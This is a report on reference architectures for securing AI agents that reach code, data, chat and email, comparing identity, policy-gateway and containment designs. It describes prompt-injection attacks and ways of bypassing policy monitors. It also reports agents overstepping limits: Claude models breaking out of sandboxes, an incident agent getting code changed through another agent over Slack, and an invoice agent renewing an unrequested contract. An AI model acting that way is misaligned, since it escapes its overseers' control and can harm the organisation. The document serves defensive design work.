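# Reference architectures for securing AI agents with access to code, data, chat and email

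## What these agents do and what a security architecture separates

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked why last night's build failed can fetch the build log, open the source file it points to, change a line, run the tests and read the results. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next one. To do this for an engineering team, the agent needs access to the team's code, databases, chat and email. A reference architecture is a reusable design for giving it that access safely. It specifies which component establishes the agent's identity, which decides what the agent may do, which connects it to tools and which records its actions.

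The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions and context and runs its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the agent to another system, such as a request to read a file or send an email. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to give it, and the harness carries out the operation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on, even though everything the model does passes through the harness.

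The common standard for connecting agents to tools and data is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. A service such as GitHub or Slack runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools, and an agent whose harness supports the protocol can call them. The July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. They also show a complete tool call, which is an ordinary web request. Its headers carry the method ("tools/call") and the tool's name ("search"), and its body adds the argument, a query for "otters". Because the tool's name is in a header, a gateway (the single point through which tool calls must pass and where policy applies) can refuse a call without opening the body. The headers do not show the arguments, though, and for an email the most important argument is the recipient.

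The protocol leaves many decisions to whoever deploys it. Its specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own, based on context. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but does not specify how to ask for approval.

### What a connected agent can do

The MCP server that GitHub (2026) publishes lets an agent search and read code, create branches, push and delete files, start automated build jobs, and open or merge pull requests (a pull request is a proposed change, and merging accepts it into the code). GitHub lists the same required scope for reading a file, deleting a file and merging a pull request. A scope is the set of resources and actions that a credential permits, so if a team grants this scope to let an agent read code, the credential also permits the agent to delete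 it. The team has to restrict access in another way, such as using the server's read-only mode or the setting that exposes only the tools the team names.

Databases raise the same problem. Supabase, a database hosting company, has a server with tools that run queries, change a database's structure and delete its branches. Supabase recommends using read-only mode by default, which runs every query as a database user without write permission.

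Slack lets an agent search public and private channels, fetch a channel's complete history, send messages, create channels and upload files. Its scopes are finer than GitHub's, with separate scopes for searching private channels and for sending messages. Slack also advises caution about connecting other MCP servers alongside its own, which seems right because an agent can send out through one server what it reads through another.

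What an agent can do with a mailbox depends on the connector. The Gmail server in Google's *Configure MCP server* searches mail, retrieves threads, labels messages and creates drafts, while the one in Workato's *Gmail MCP server* can also send. An administrator might approve either as "Gmail access", even though only Workato's server lets an agent send a message without waiting for a person.

### Prompt injection, and why a valid credential is not enough

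All four systems hold untrusted content, which is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written or changed. Examples include bug reports on a public repository, database fields that customers fill in, and most incoming mail. The model receives this content in the same stream of text as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection is text in that content that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the standard example in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). A stranger's email carries hidden instructions, and the agent that reads it gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker.

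The attack can also work through a database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recounts a demonstration in which the firm General Analysis planted instructions in a database field. When a developer's agent read the field, the instructions directed it to pull private data and write it back to the same database, where the attacker could see it.

Training has made models harder to fool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Newer models may well do better. But OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. An attacker who can send one email can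 also usually send a hundred, so a designer has to plan for some injections to succeed.

When an attack succeeds, the agent typically acts with its own valid credentials. The mail server receives a message from a known account that is allowed to send it. A credential shows that a system should let the caller in, but it doesn't show that anybody wanted this particular action. An agent can also take an unwanted action without an attacker.

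OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, but nobody asked for a renewal, and signing a contract legally binds the company. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing serves the task, and the payment would pass every check on vendor and amount. OpenAI wants the agent's authority limited to the task, plus an approval that the agent cannot give itself.

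### Three sources of harm and one measure of it

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts. An outside attacker may use prompt injection or attack the software around the model in conventional ways. A user may direct the agent to do damage, out of malice or carelessness, for instance by having it run a destructive command they don't understand. The model may also make mistakes or overstep without anyone directing it to. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models break out of a sandbox (an environment that restricts the files, processes and network a running agent can reach) just to finish a task. Willing (2026) reported in *The AI Agent Security Risks CX Leaders Need to Address* that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of their models reaching real outside systems.

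According to Anthropic's engineers, the third kind of harm may not fade as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. His team had an agent that helped with security incidents. It could read production logs, use Slack and draft a document for the review afterwards. In November 2025 the team moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause, observed that the responsible human had not arrived, and asked another agent on Slack, one that could write code, for a fix. The first agent had no permission to change code, but its permission to send chat messages was enough to get a fix written. A person reviewed the fix before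 it went to production, so no harm was done, but a list of the agent's permissions would not have predicted the behaviour.

Because of cases like this, designers measure an agent by its blast radius, which is the harm still possible, with all controls working, if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. This definition doesn't depend on the cause, so the same limit can protect against an attacker, a careless user and an overeager model. Clinton estimates blast radius roughly as scope times severity, so one exposed file counts for less than a whole organisation's files. OpenAI distinguishes it from an agent's reachable surface, which is everything the agent can read, change or send to, and from its maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else must decide.

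The distinctions matter for an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad email on its own. But it has still read the sensitive records, and the approval step does not stop it from sending that data out through any other channel it has.

### Four functions along one request

A security architecture separates identity, policy, tool access and monitoring. An example from OpenAI involves all four. A developer asks a coding agent with access to the relevant private repository to fix a parser bug. The task allows the agent to read the code, run tests the team has approved and propose its fix as a draft pull request. It does not include releasing code to production.

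When the developer passes the request to the agent, the system must identify both as principals. A principal is a person, program or agent that the system can identify and grant rights to. The agent works with delegated access, which means that it uses rights on behalf of a named person and the system records both identities. It gets a short-lived credential for this task.

The agent starts reading the repository and finds instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. If the model follows these instructions, its tool calls go to the gateway, where a policy engine outside the model allows, denies or escalates each proposed action. The engine lets the agent save work to a separate branch, which fits the task, but doesn't let it install the unapproved package.

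Tool access covers the path from the gateway to the resource. The connector offers only certain tools, the credential grants access only to certain resources, and the repository applies its own protections, which can block a change that removes a security test even if the gateway allowed it. Monitoring covers the whole path, recording the developer, the agent, the task, each attempted action and its destination, the decision and any resulting change. The agent may have wasted time or proposed a bad fix, but nothing harmful has reached production.

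Each function should keep working when another fails, since all of them sometimes do. If a thief copies the agent's credential, the identity function has failed, but policy can still refuse a merge. If an administrator writes a rule too loosely, an agent whose credential lacks merge rights still cannot merge. OpenAI points out that an update may add a write action to a connector that was read-only when approved. A policy that denies unreviewed actions then has to block that action. If logging fails, the other functions must keep refusing calls even though nobody is watching.

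Monitoring is the control least able to replace the others. Anthropic's engineers observe that when a poisoned document gets an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Good logs help investigators assess the damage afterwards, but they may not trigger an alarm.

Separating these functions helps little if one cause can defeat two of them. If the policy check is a second model that reads the same poisoned file as the agent, the same sentence may mislead both. If the agent can open the file that holds its credential, whoever controls the agent can also take its identity. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) therefore assumes that a breach has already happened, and warns that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

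### Three published designs and the question between them

The three designs from mid-2026 use different vocabulary but share several principles. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum all want narrow access, treat what the agent reads as a possible attack, and don't rely on the model's good behaviour as the only safeguard. They differ in emphasis. OpenAI's August guide is mostly about authority: who started the task, what it covers, and whether the affected system enforces that limit itself. Anthropic's May account puts containment first and steering the model second, and leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. The Frontier Model Forum's June brief sorts controls by layer (model, system, harness, tools) and by whether they are deterministic, like a blocked network address, or probabilistic, like a classifier that usually spots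 an attack. It is also the most open about how restrictions make agents less useful, and it lists identity among the unsolved problems. The three do not carry equal weight as evidence, because Anthropic describes failures in its own products, while OpenAI's main examples are hypothetical and the Forum surveys other people's work. They are also not independent of one another, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both members of the Forum.

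Most designers would keep all four functions, but they disagree about which boundary to rely on most when the model is fooled. Some would rely on identity, giving each agent its own short-lived credentials so that a fooled agent has little authority to misuse. Others trust a policy engine that checks every tool call against rules the model cannot alter. Containment restricts what the agent's environment can reach and where data can go, on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. Staged writes let the agent propose a change that a separate component checks and carries out. A more radical approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Another option is to rely on the judgement of better-trained models, of other models that review them, or of people who approve risky steps. Some designers expect a few attacks to get past all of these defences, so they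 concentrate on recording what agents do, stopping them quickly and revoking their access.

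## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Companies manage each employee's access through an account. They attach rights to it, read the logs under that name and close it when the employee leaves. Designers who base agent security on identity want to manage agents the same way, which they argue requires giving each agent its own account. If an agent uses a developer's password, a rule that stops the agent from merging code also stops the developer. Anything the agent deletes is logged under the developer's name, and an administrator can't shut the agent out without shutting out the developer too.

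*Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes password sharing as an old problem that has returned with agents. Security staff have told people for decades not to share passwords, but people now give their passwords and keys to agents because that is the quickest way to get an agent working. The keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

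The most detailed proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It describes access control as a stack in which each layer relies on the ones below it. At the bottom is a unique identifier for the agent, then a credential that proves it, and further up are authorization, monitoring and policy. Probably the best argument for putting identity first comes from Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), who point out in *Delegation Without Trust* that a policy engine that applies its rules perfectly to a forged or stolen credential still lets in the wrong principal. Many of the people who argue this way work for companies that sell identity systems, including Okta and Ping Identity. Their claims about how much identity can do therefore need scrutiny,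 but the other layers do depend on it.

### What three arrangements leave in the log

Suppose Dana, a developer, asks an agent called build-fixer to clear old branches out of the payments repository, and it deletes one a colleague still needs. The log will record the deletion under whichever account the agent used.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What it takes to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "automation-bot deleted branch" | Disabling an account that other agents and scripts also use |
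| Impersonation | "dana deleted branch" | Disabling Dana's own access |
| Delegated access | "build-fixer, for dana, deleted branch" | Revoking build-fixer's credential while Dana keeps working |

Several programs use a shared service account, which belongs to no person, so the log doesn't show which program acted or who asked it to. The account also tends to accumulate permissions, because it needs enough for the most demanding job any of those programs does.

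Impersonation is common with coding agents, which often run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account. If an agent deletes a branch, the log entry is the same as if the developer had typed the command. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action they deny. Neither the developer nor the employer can prove who deleted the branch.

For delegated access, Kasselman and colleagues describe a credential with one field for the agent and another for the person it acts for. They also require the audit record to include at least the agent, the person, the resource, the action requested, the decision, the time, a number that links related events, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation and its cause.

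In practice, the name of the acting party can get lost. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have a field for this name but don't define a consistent way to use it across different kinds of credential. Two services can therefore both follow the standards and still record the same delegation differently. A team that connects its agent to an outside service should check what that service's log shows.

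### A credential for one task

Dana next asks build-fixer to fix a checkout bug that customers have reported. The agent needs access to the payments repository and the support mailbox for the length of the task. Granting that access takes several steps, most of which use OAuth, the standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

First, Dana's browser opens a sign-in page on the authorization server, the system that issues credentials. She proves who she is, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access. The server then sends a one-time code back to the runtime, the software that runs the agent. The runtime never handles her password.

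The runtime then has to prove its own identity. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs to identify itself to other software. They recommend identifying it with a system such as SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which many companies already use for ordinary server programs. SPIFFE gives each workload a unique name consisting of the organisation's domain and a path, for example "agents/build-fixer" at the company's domain. A separate component checks evidence about the program, such as which software it is and where it runs, before issuing a credential in that name. The credential is short-lived and comes with a cryptographic key that the runtime can use to prove the name is its own. A static API key can't prove this, because anyone who copies the key can use it.

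The runtime uses Dana's code and its own credential to request an access token from the authorization server. An access token is a string that software attaches to its requests to show what access it has. This one serves as the task token, and it identifies Dana and build-fixer, lists the scope and gives an expiry time. It still grants more access than any one request needs, because it covers both the repository and the mailbox.

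The runtime uses OAuth token exchange, a standard request in which a program presents one token and receives another, usually with narrower rights or a different destination. It gets one short-lived token for the repository server and another for the mail server. Each token names the server it is for, and a server must reject any token that names a different one, which is called audience binding. An attacker who takes over the mail server therefore can't use the tokens that arrive there to access the repository.

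Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers credentials, requires audience binding for servers that use its OAuth scheme. The client (the agent's side of the connection) must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token is meant for it. The server may not pass the token to another service, so a repository server that needs something from a system behind it must obtain a separate token.

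None of these credentials should reach the model. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement, because injected text cannot get a model to reveal a key it has never seen. The runtime attaches the token after the model writes its tool call.

One remaining weakness is that MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A thief who copies the repository token can use it at the repository until it expires. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove with each request that it holds a matching key.

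The other weakness is harder to fix. Somebody has to turn a task such as "fix the checkout bug" into a list of permitted repositories, mailboxes and actions, and Kasselman and colleagues treat that step as out of scope for their draft. The system can convey narrow permissions very securely, but it doesn't help anyone choose them.

### Effective rights as an intersection

Delegated access has a simple rule for what an agent may do. If U is the set of the user's rights, A the most that the organisation ever lets this agent do (its ceiling), and T the scope of the task, then the agent's effective rights are

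U ∩ A ∩ T

An action has to be in all three sets. Suppose Dana makes a broad request, asking build-fixer to read the customers' complaints, fix the bug, update the deployment settings in the infrastructure repository and email the customers when it has finished.

| Right | Dana | Agent's ceiling | Task | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payments repository | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
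| Write to a branch in payments | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Write to the infrastructure repository | no | yes | yes | no |
| Read the website repository | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read the support mailbox | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Send from Dana's mailbox | yes | no | yes | no |

Dana cannot change the infrastructure repository, so build-fixer cannot change it for her, even though it does so for other people. She may send email, but the security team never lets this agent send it. The task does not involve the website repository, so the agent cannot read it today.

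The other two arrangements each apply only part of the rule. An agent that impersonates Dana gets all the rights in her column, five of the six, and an agent on a shared account gets the five in the ceiling column no matter who is asking. The shared-account agent could therefore change the infrastructure repository at the request of a colleague with almost no rights. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

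When one agent hands work to another, the same rule lets the second agent use only those of its rights that are already in the intersection, so a handover can never add rights. Clinton's incident agent at Anthropic got around this rule by asking for a fix over Slack. Another agent answered and wrote the code using its own rights, which the first agent lacked.

The rule can also be no more specific than the scopes a service offers. "Write to a branch in payments" is easy to put in a table, but the scope that GitHub's MCP server lists is too broad to express it. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST recommends looking at, allows more detailed requests, but it helps only where the service supports it.

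### Company-wide sign-in for MCP

Ordinarily, each employee connects each MCP server and approves its access individually. A new hire may have to do this dozens of times. Someone can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and the security team has no single record of who connected what. In June 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that an extension to address these problems was stable.

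The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system behind its single sign-on, such as Okta. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the sequence. Dana signs in to her agent's client with her work account, and the client keeps the signed proof of her login. When the client needs the company's issue tracker, it sends that proof to the identity provider and requests access. The provider checks Dana's groups, role and any other conditions administrators have set, and returns a signed statement only if she qualifies. The statement is called an ID-JAG, a format that Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) define in a separate IETF draft. The client presents it to the issue tracker's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.

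Dana sees no consent screens, and the administrators can remove her access to every server from one place. How quickly that stops a token already in use matters mostly during an incident. The policy concerns employees, though, and uses Dana's groups and roles to determine which servers her client may use. That is mostly the user's part of the intersection, so the agent's ceiling and the task's scope still have to be set elsewhere.

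Adoption was partial at launch. Model Context Protocol named Okta as the first identity provider, Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies, including Atlassian, Figma and Supabase, as server providers. Slack was still adding support, and neither GitHub nor Gmail was on the list, so an engineering team with all four of the systems described earlier could have used the extension only for its database. Atlassian described its support as a private beta. The extension also needs the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server to work together, and Model Context Protocol has set up an interest group to collect reports of combinations that don't.

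### The MCP changes of July 2026

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 also tightened the ordinary OAuth steps. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and notes that none is new to OAuth. They matter more for agents because an agent may deal with many authorization servers run by different organisations, one of which might be hostile.

A hostile authorization server can try to make the client send it a login code that an honest server issued. Under the new rules, before Dana signs in, the client records which server it expects to respond. If the response names an issuer, the client compares that name with its record before using the code. If the server has advertised that it includes its name but leaves it out, the client must reject the response. The client still accepts a response with no name from a server that hasn't advertised this, although according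 to the specification, a later version is expected to require the name.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that a client must store its credentials under the name of the server that issued them and never use them with another server. The new version also discourages clients from registering automatically with each authorization server, and recommends that they instead publish a description of themselves at a fixed address, where any server can fetch it.

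One of the six refinements makes long tasks easier but can widen an agent's access. When an agent's token lacks a scope that it needs, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. Under the specification, the client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that the agent keeps access it still needs. An agent that starts with permission to read files and later has to write one ends up with both permissions. Over a long task, the token can grow to cover everything the agent has accessed. A prompt injection could start the same process by getting the agent to attempt a call beyond its scope, and Dana may then see a request for more access in the middle of work she wants finished. NIST warns that people who see many such requests learn to click "allow" without reading. If the authorization server enforced a maximum set of scopes, the token could not grow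 beyond it, whatever Dana clicked.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so these protections apply only where a server uses them. Under the specification, servers that run on the user's machine and talk directly to the client should take their credentials from the local environment instead. Many coding agents use such servers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

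### Standards still in draft

The US government's main effort in this area comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project in February. It would cover agents inside an organisation, with software development as one of three possible uses, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE.

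Much of the paper consists of questions, and some are central to the identity position. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources into something more sensitive than any one of them, which a list of permissions for each source would not cover.

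The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two companies that sell identity products took different views in their responses. SpruceID (2026) wants the environment in which an agent runs to receive an identity and a set of capabilities together, so that the two form one boundary around the agent. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), written for the password manager 1Password, argues that agent identity is several problems, including how to enrol an agent and how to verify what is running, and that no single mechanism solves them all. NIST also ran a separate consultation on securing agents in general. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that scoped credentials, a policy layer with fixed rules, and monitoring that can undo an agent's actions were among the most frequent requests in those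 filings, so few respondents seem to have expected identity controls alone to be enough.

There is no finished design to copy yet. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and offers a summary of the responses. (The centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper had "AI".) Galluzzo's description of a conference session on 10 November still called the demonstration "planned". The IETF work has moved a little further. By September a working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, but that is also a work in progress. A team building today can use the parts, most of which are mature, but has to decide how to combine them.

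### Frameworks tested against a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi tried to measure how far existing agent software provides this. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They derive eight requirements from these threats, including rights that only shrink at each handover, credentials that work only for their owner, and decisions made outside the model.

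They then examined three popular toolkits for building agents and the MCP authorization specification. For LangGraph they ran a real program with a script in place of the model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. None of the toolkits met any of the eight requirements by default. MCP met some in part, mainly because each of its tokens is valid for only one server, but it has no means of narrowing rights when one agent delegates to another. None of the toolkits claims to be an authorization system, so their result is less serious than it sounds, but a developer who assumes that they limit an agent's tool calls would be wrong.

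The paper also presents a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues narrower tokens at each handover and checks every call. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each decision took under three millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

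Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. Their test used no live model. The average of 1.5 reflects the tasks they chose to delegate, so it doesn't show that real tasks are that small. The test does support their more modest point that a compromised agent's reach depends on its task and stays the same as the company adds systems. The broker failed in one case, as they expected. A stolen token works if an attacker can pass off a program as the victim's workload. The whole scheme therefore depends on the check the runtime goes through before it gets its first credential.

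The claim that the broker blocks the confused deputy is the one I would read most narrowly.

Dantuluri and Sundi define that threat as an agent using its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. The broker checks a token's signature, owner, expiry and limits, none of which shows the purpose it is used for. The misuse it blocked must therefore have fallen outside the token's limits.

### A fooled agent with a valid identity

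The main objection to relying on identity is that an agent can misuse the access it has been given. A reader commenting on NIST's post argued that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. In Dana's example, a message in the support mailbox might tell build-fixer to copy other customers' complaints into a file in the payments repository, where many more employees can read them. The permission checks would allow both actions, because the agent may read the mailbox and write to the repository. Every token would be genuine, and the log would correctly show that build-fixer acted for Dana.

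Defenders of the identity approach reply that the attacker got very little. Build-fixer could not send the complaints to an outside address, change the infrastructure repository or open the website's code, and its tokens soon expired. With a shared account or Dana's own login, the same message could have done far more. Bu (2026) argued similarly on the IETF working group's mailing list that even when an injection confuses the part of an agent that plans, the part that uses the credentials still applies a narrower policy.

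This reply works well when the task is narrow and known in advance, but it is weaker for a request such as "find out why last night's build failed", which might lead an agent through a dozen repositories, several log stores and a chat channel. The team can grant all of that access at the start, which makes the intersection large, or grant it piece by piece, which adds permissions to the token and sends Dana the prompts. NIST adds that a tightly limited agent may still find and use a forgotten credential, in which case the limits on its own token no longer matter.

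Even a well-chosen scope permits every use of the rights it grants. A token that lets an agent send email lets it reply to a customer and also forward the customer's file to a stranger. To allow the first and block the second, a policy engine has to check the recipient and contents of each call.

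## Checking every tool call against rules outside the model

Build-fixer's GitHub credential may let it merge pull requests and delete files as well as read code. OpenAI argues that connecting an agent to a tool should not give it permission to do everything the tool can do, because searching tickets, changing records and administering a service carry very different risks. A gateway with a policy engine checks each call before it reaches the service, so a team can set different rules for different actions.

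The best argument for this design is that the rules hold even when the model is fooled. If a rule outside the model forbids merging code, the system refuses the merge even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. An instruction in the model's prompt can't guarantee this.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop customer who wants to exchange an item. A note planted in the shop's data tells the agent to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The paper's policy engine refuses the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The engine gets both facts from the shop's own systems, so a false claim in the note that the customer has agreed would not change the decision.

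### Three properties of a reference monitor

A reference monitor is a security component that checks every access. The idea goes back to a 1972 study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. Every call must pass through the monitor, the program it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. Agents make each of these requirements hard to meet.

An agent can bypass the monitor if it has a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Suppose the gateway refuses build-fixer's request to merge, but the agent finds a developer's GitHub key in a configuration file. With a shell and open network access, it can use the key to send the same request straight to GitHub. Calls to tools built into the agent's own software can also bypass the monitor. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its policy engine either as a library inside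 the agent's software or as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it misses calls to built-in tools.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the monitor. If the policy is a file in a repository that a coding agent can edit, the agent can rewrite its own rules. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy on a separate server. About ten lines of code on the agent's side send each call to the server and carry out its decision. This protects the rules, but an agent that can edit its own harness could still remove those lines.

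Sankar and colleagues have taken verification furthest. They wrote their engine in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved that it allows a call only when the policy does. One set of policies has 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines. The proof rules out bugs in the decision procedure, but it can't detect a missing rule. It also assumes that every consequential call passes through the monitor, so the shell remains a problem.

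### Judging a call

In AgentGuard, a policy can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination and the history of the session. The server then allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Suppose the security team now lets build-fixer write to customers from the support mailbox. The engine might receive either of these calls:

| What the engine checks | A normal reply | A leak |
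|---|---|---|
| Principal | build-fixer, for Dana | build-fixer, for Dana |
| Tool | send email | send email |
| Arguments | a short message | a message with a customer file attached |
| Destination | the customer who opened the ticket | an unknown outside address |
| Earlier calls | read this ticket | read forty other tickets |

The principal and the tool are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on those would have to allow both or refuse both. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for testing policy guards, builds its test cases around this problem. Every violating call uses a permitted tool, for example to transfer an amount above the limit.

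A short policy for the mailbox could look like this:

```
EMAIL, support mailbox
allow   sending, if every recipient is the customer who opened
        this task's ticket or a member of the payments team
forbid  sending, if the message has an attachment
refuse  everything else
```

And one for the repository:

```
REPOSITORY, payments
allow   reading files
allow   pushing to a branch whose name starts with "build-fixer/"
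allow   opening a pull request, if it is a draft
forbid  merging a pull request
refuse  everything else
```

Both are plain-English versions of the kind of rule Progent uses, which allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. Progent applies the forbid rules first, so it blocks a message with an attachment even to the right customer. It refuses any call that no rule allows. The last line would therefore refuse a merge anyway, but the rule against merging still blocks it if someone later adds a careless "allow everything in payments". The repository policy also separates reading from merging, which GitHub's scope does not.

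After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else. In tests of Sankar and colleagues' engine, adding the broken rule and a hint to each refusal reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents completed 70.9% of their tasks with explanations and 68.9% without, though that difference could be chance.

However, the email policy may not prevent a leak if the attacker is the customer who opened the ticket. If the ticket contains hidden instructions to include other people's complaints in the reply, the message still goes to an approved recipient. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found the same weakness in a small case study of a coding agent that uploads status reports. An injected instruction added a secret to the upload, and the rule allowed it because the destination was approved.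 The researchers then tried blocking any message that contained a complete line from the secret file, but some attacks got past this check by sending only the secret value. Checking the body of a message is harder than checking recipients against a list, because the same information can be written in countless ways.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

A rule that looks at one call at a time also misses harm that builds up over several calls. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give the example of an agent that may read a company's confidential server inventory for local checks and may upload a status report to GitHub. The inventory itself must not leave the company. The agent does the following:

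1. It uploads the status report.
2. It copies the inventory over the status report.
3. It uploads the status report again.

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a single-call rule has to treat them the same way. A stateful policy takes earlier events into account. Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, gives each file a label such as "public" or "sensitive", and a copy takes the label of the original. By step 3 the report is sensitive, and the rule for uploads accepts only public files. Passing the inventory through several temporary files doesn't evade the rule, because each copy keeps the label. If the agent reads a sensitive file into its own context, Tether labels the context too, since anything the agent writes afterwards may contain the data.

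Some stateful rules are much cruder and restrict the rest of a session once the agent has read something sensitive. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two such policies. Both stopped the forbidden copies, but they also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private destination. An agent investigating a bug often has to read customer data early on, so a rule like this could block most of its later work. Labels on individual files are harder to maintain but restrict the agent less.

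### Governing a shell

The policies above work because the tools are typed, meaning each has a fixed name and named arguments. For example, a rule can check the recipient field of an email tool. A shell command such as "python build.py" gives the engine very little to check, because the command would look the same whatever files the script read or servers it contacted.

Sankar and colleagues' engine refuses commands whose effects it cannot model. That is safe, but a coding agent needs a shell to build and test software. Tether instead runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file) and holds back its network traffic. From this record, Tether identifies the command's actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether keeps the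 changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. In some runs the agent did ordinary engineering work, and in others it also had a harmful side task. The researchers used the same 24 rules for every task and adjusted only the file labels and permitted locations. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.0% in the other. On the same runs, the default version of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs.

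The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required someone to judge content, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent may edit. No monitor of this kind can catch such changes. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. This is a serious gap for an engineering team, whose agents use databases all the time.

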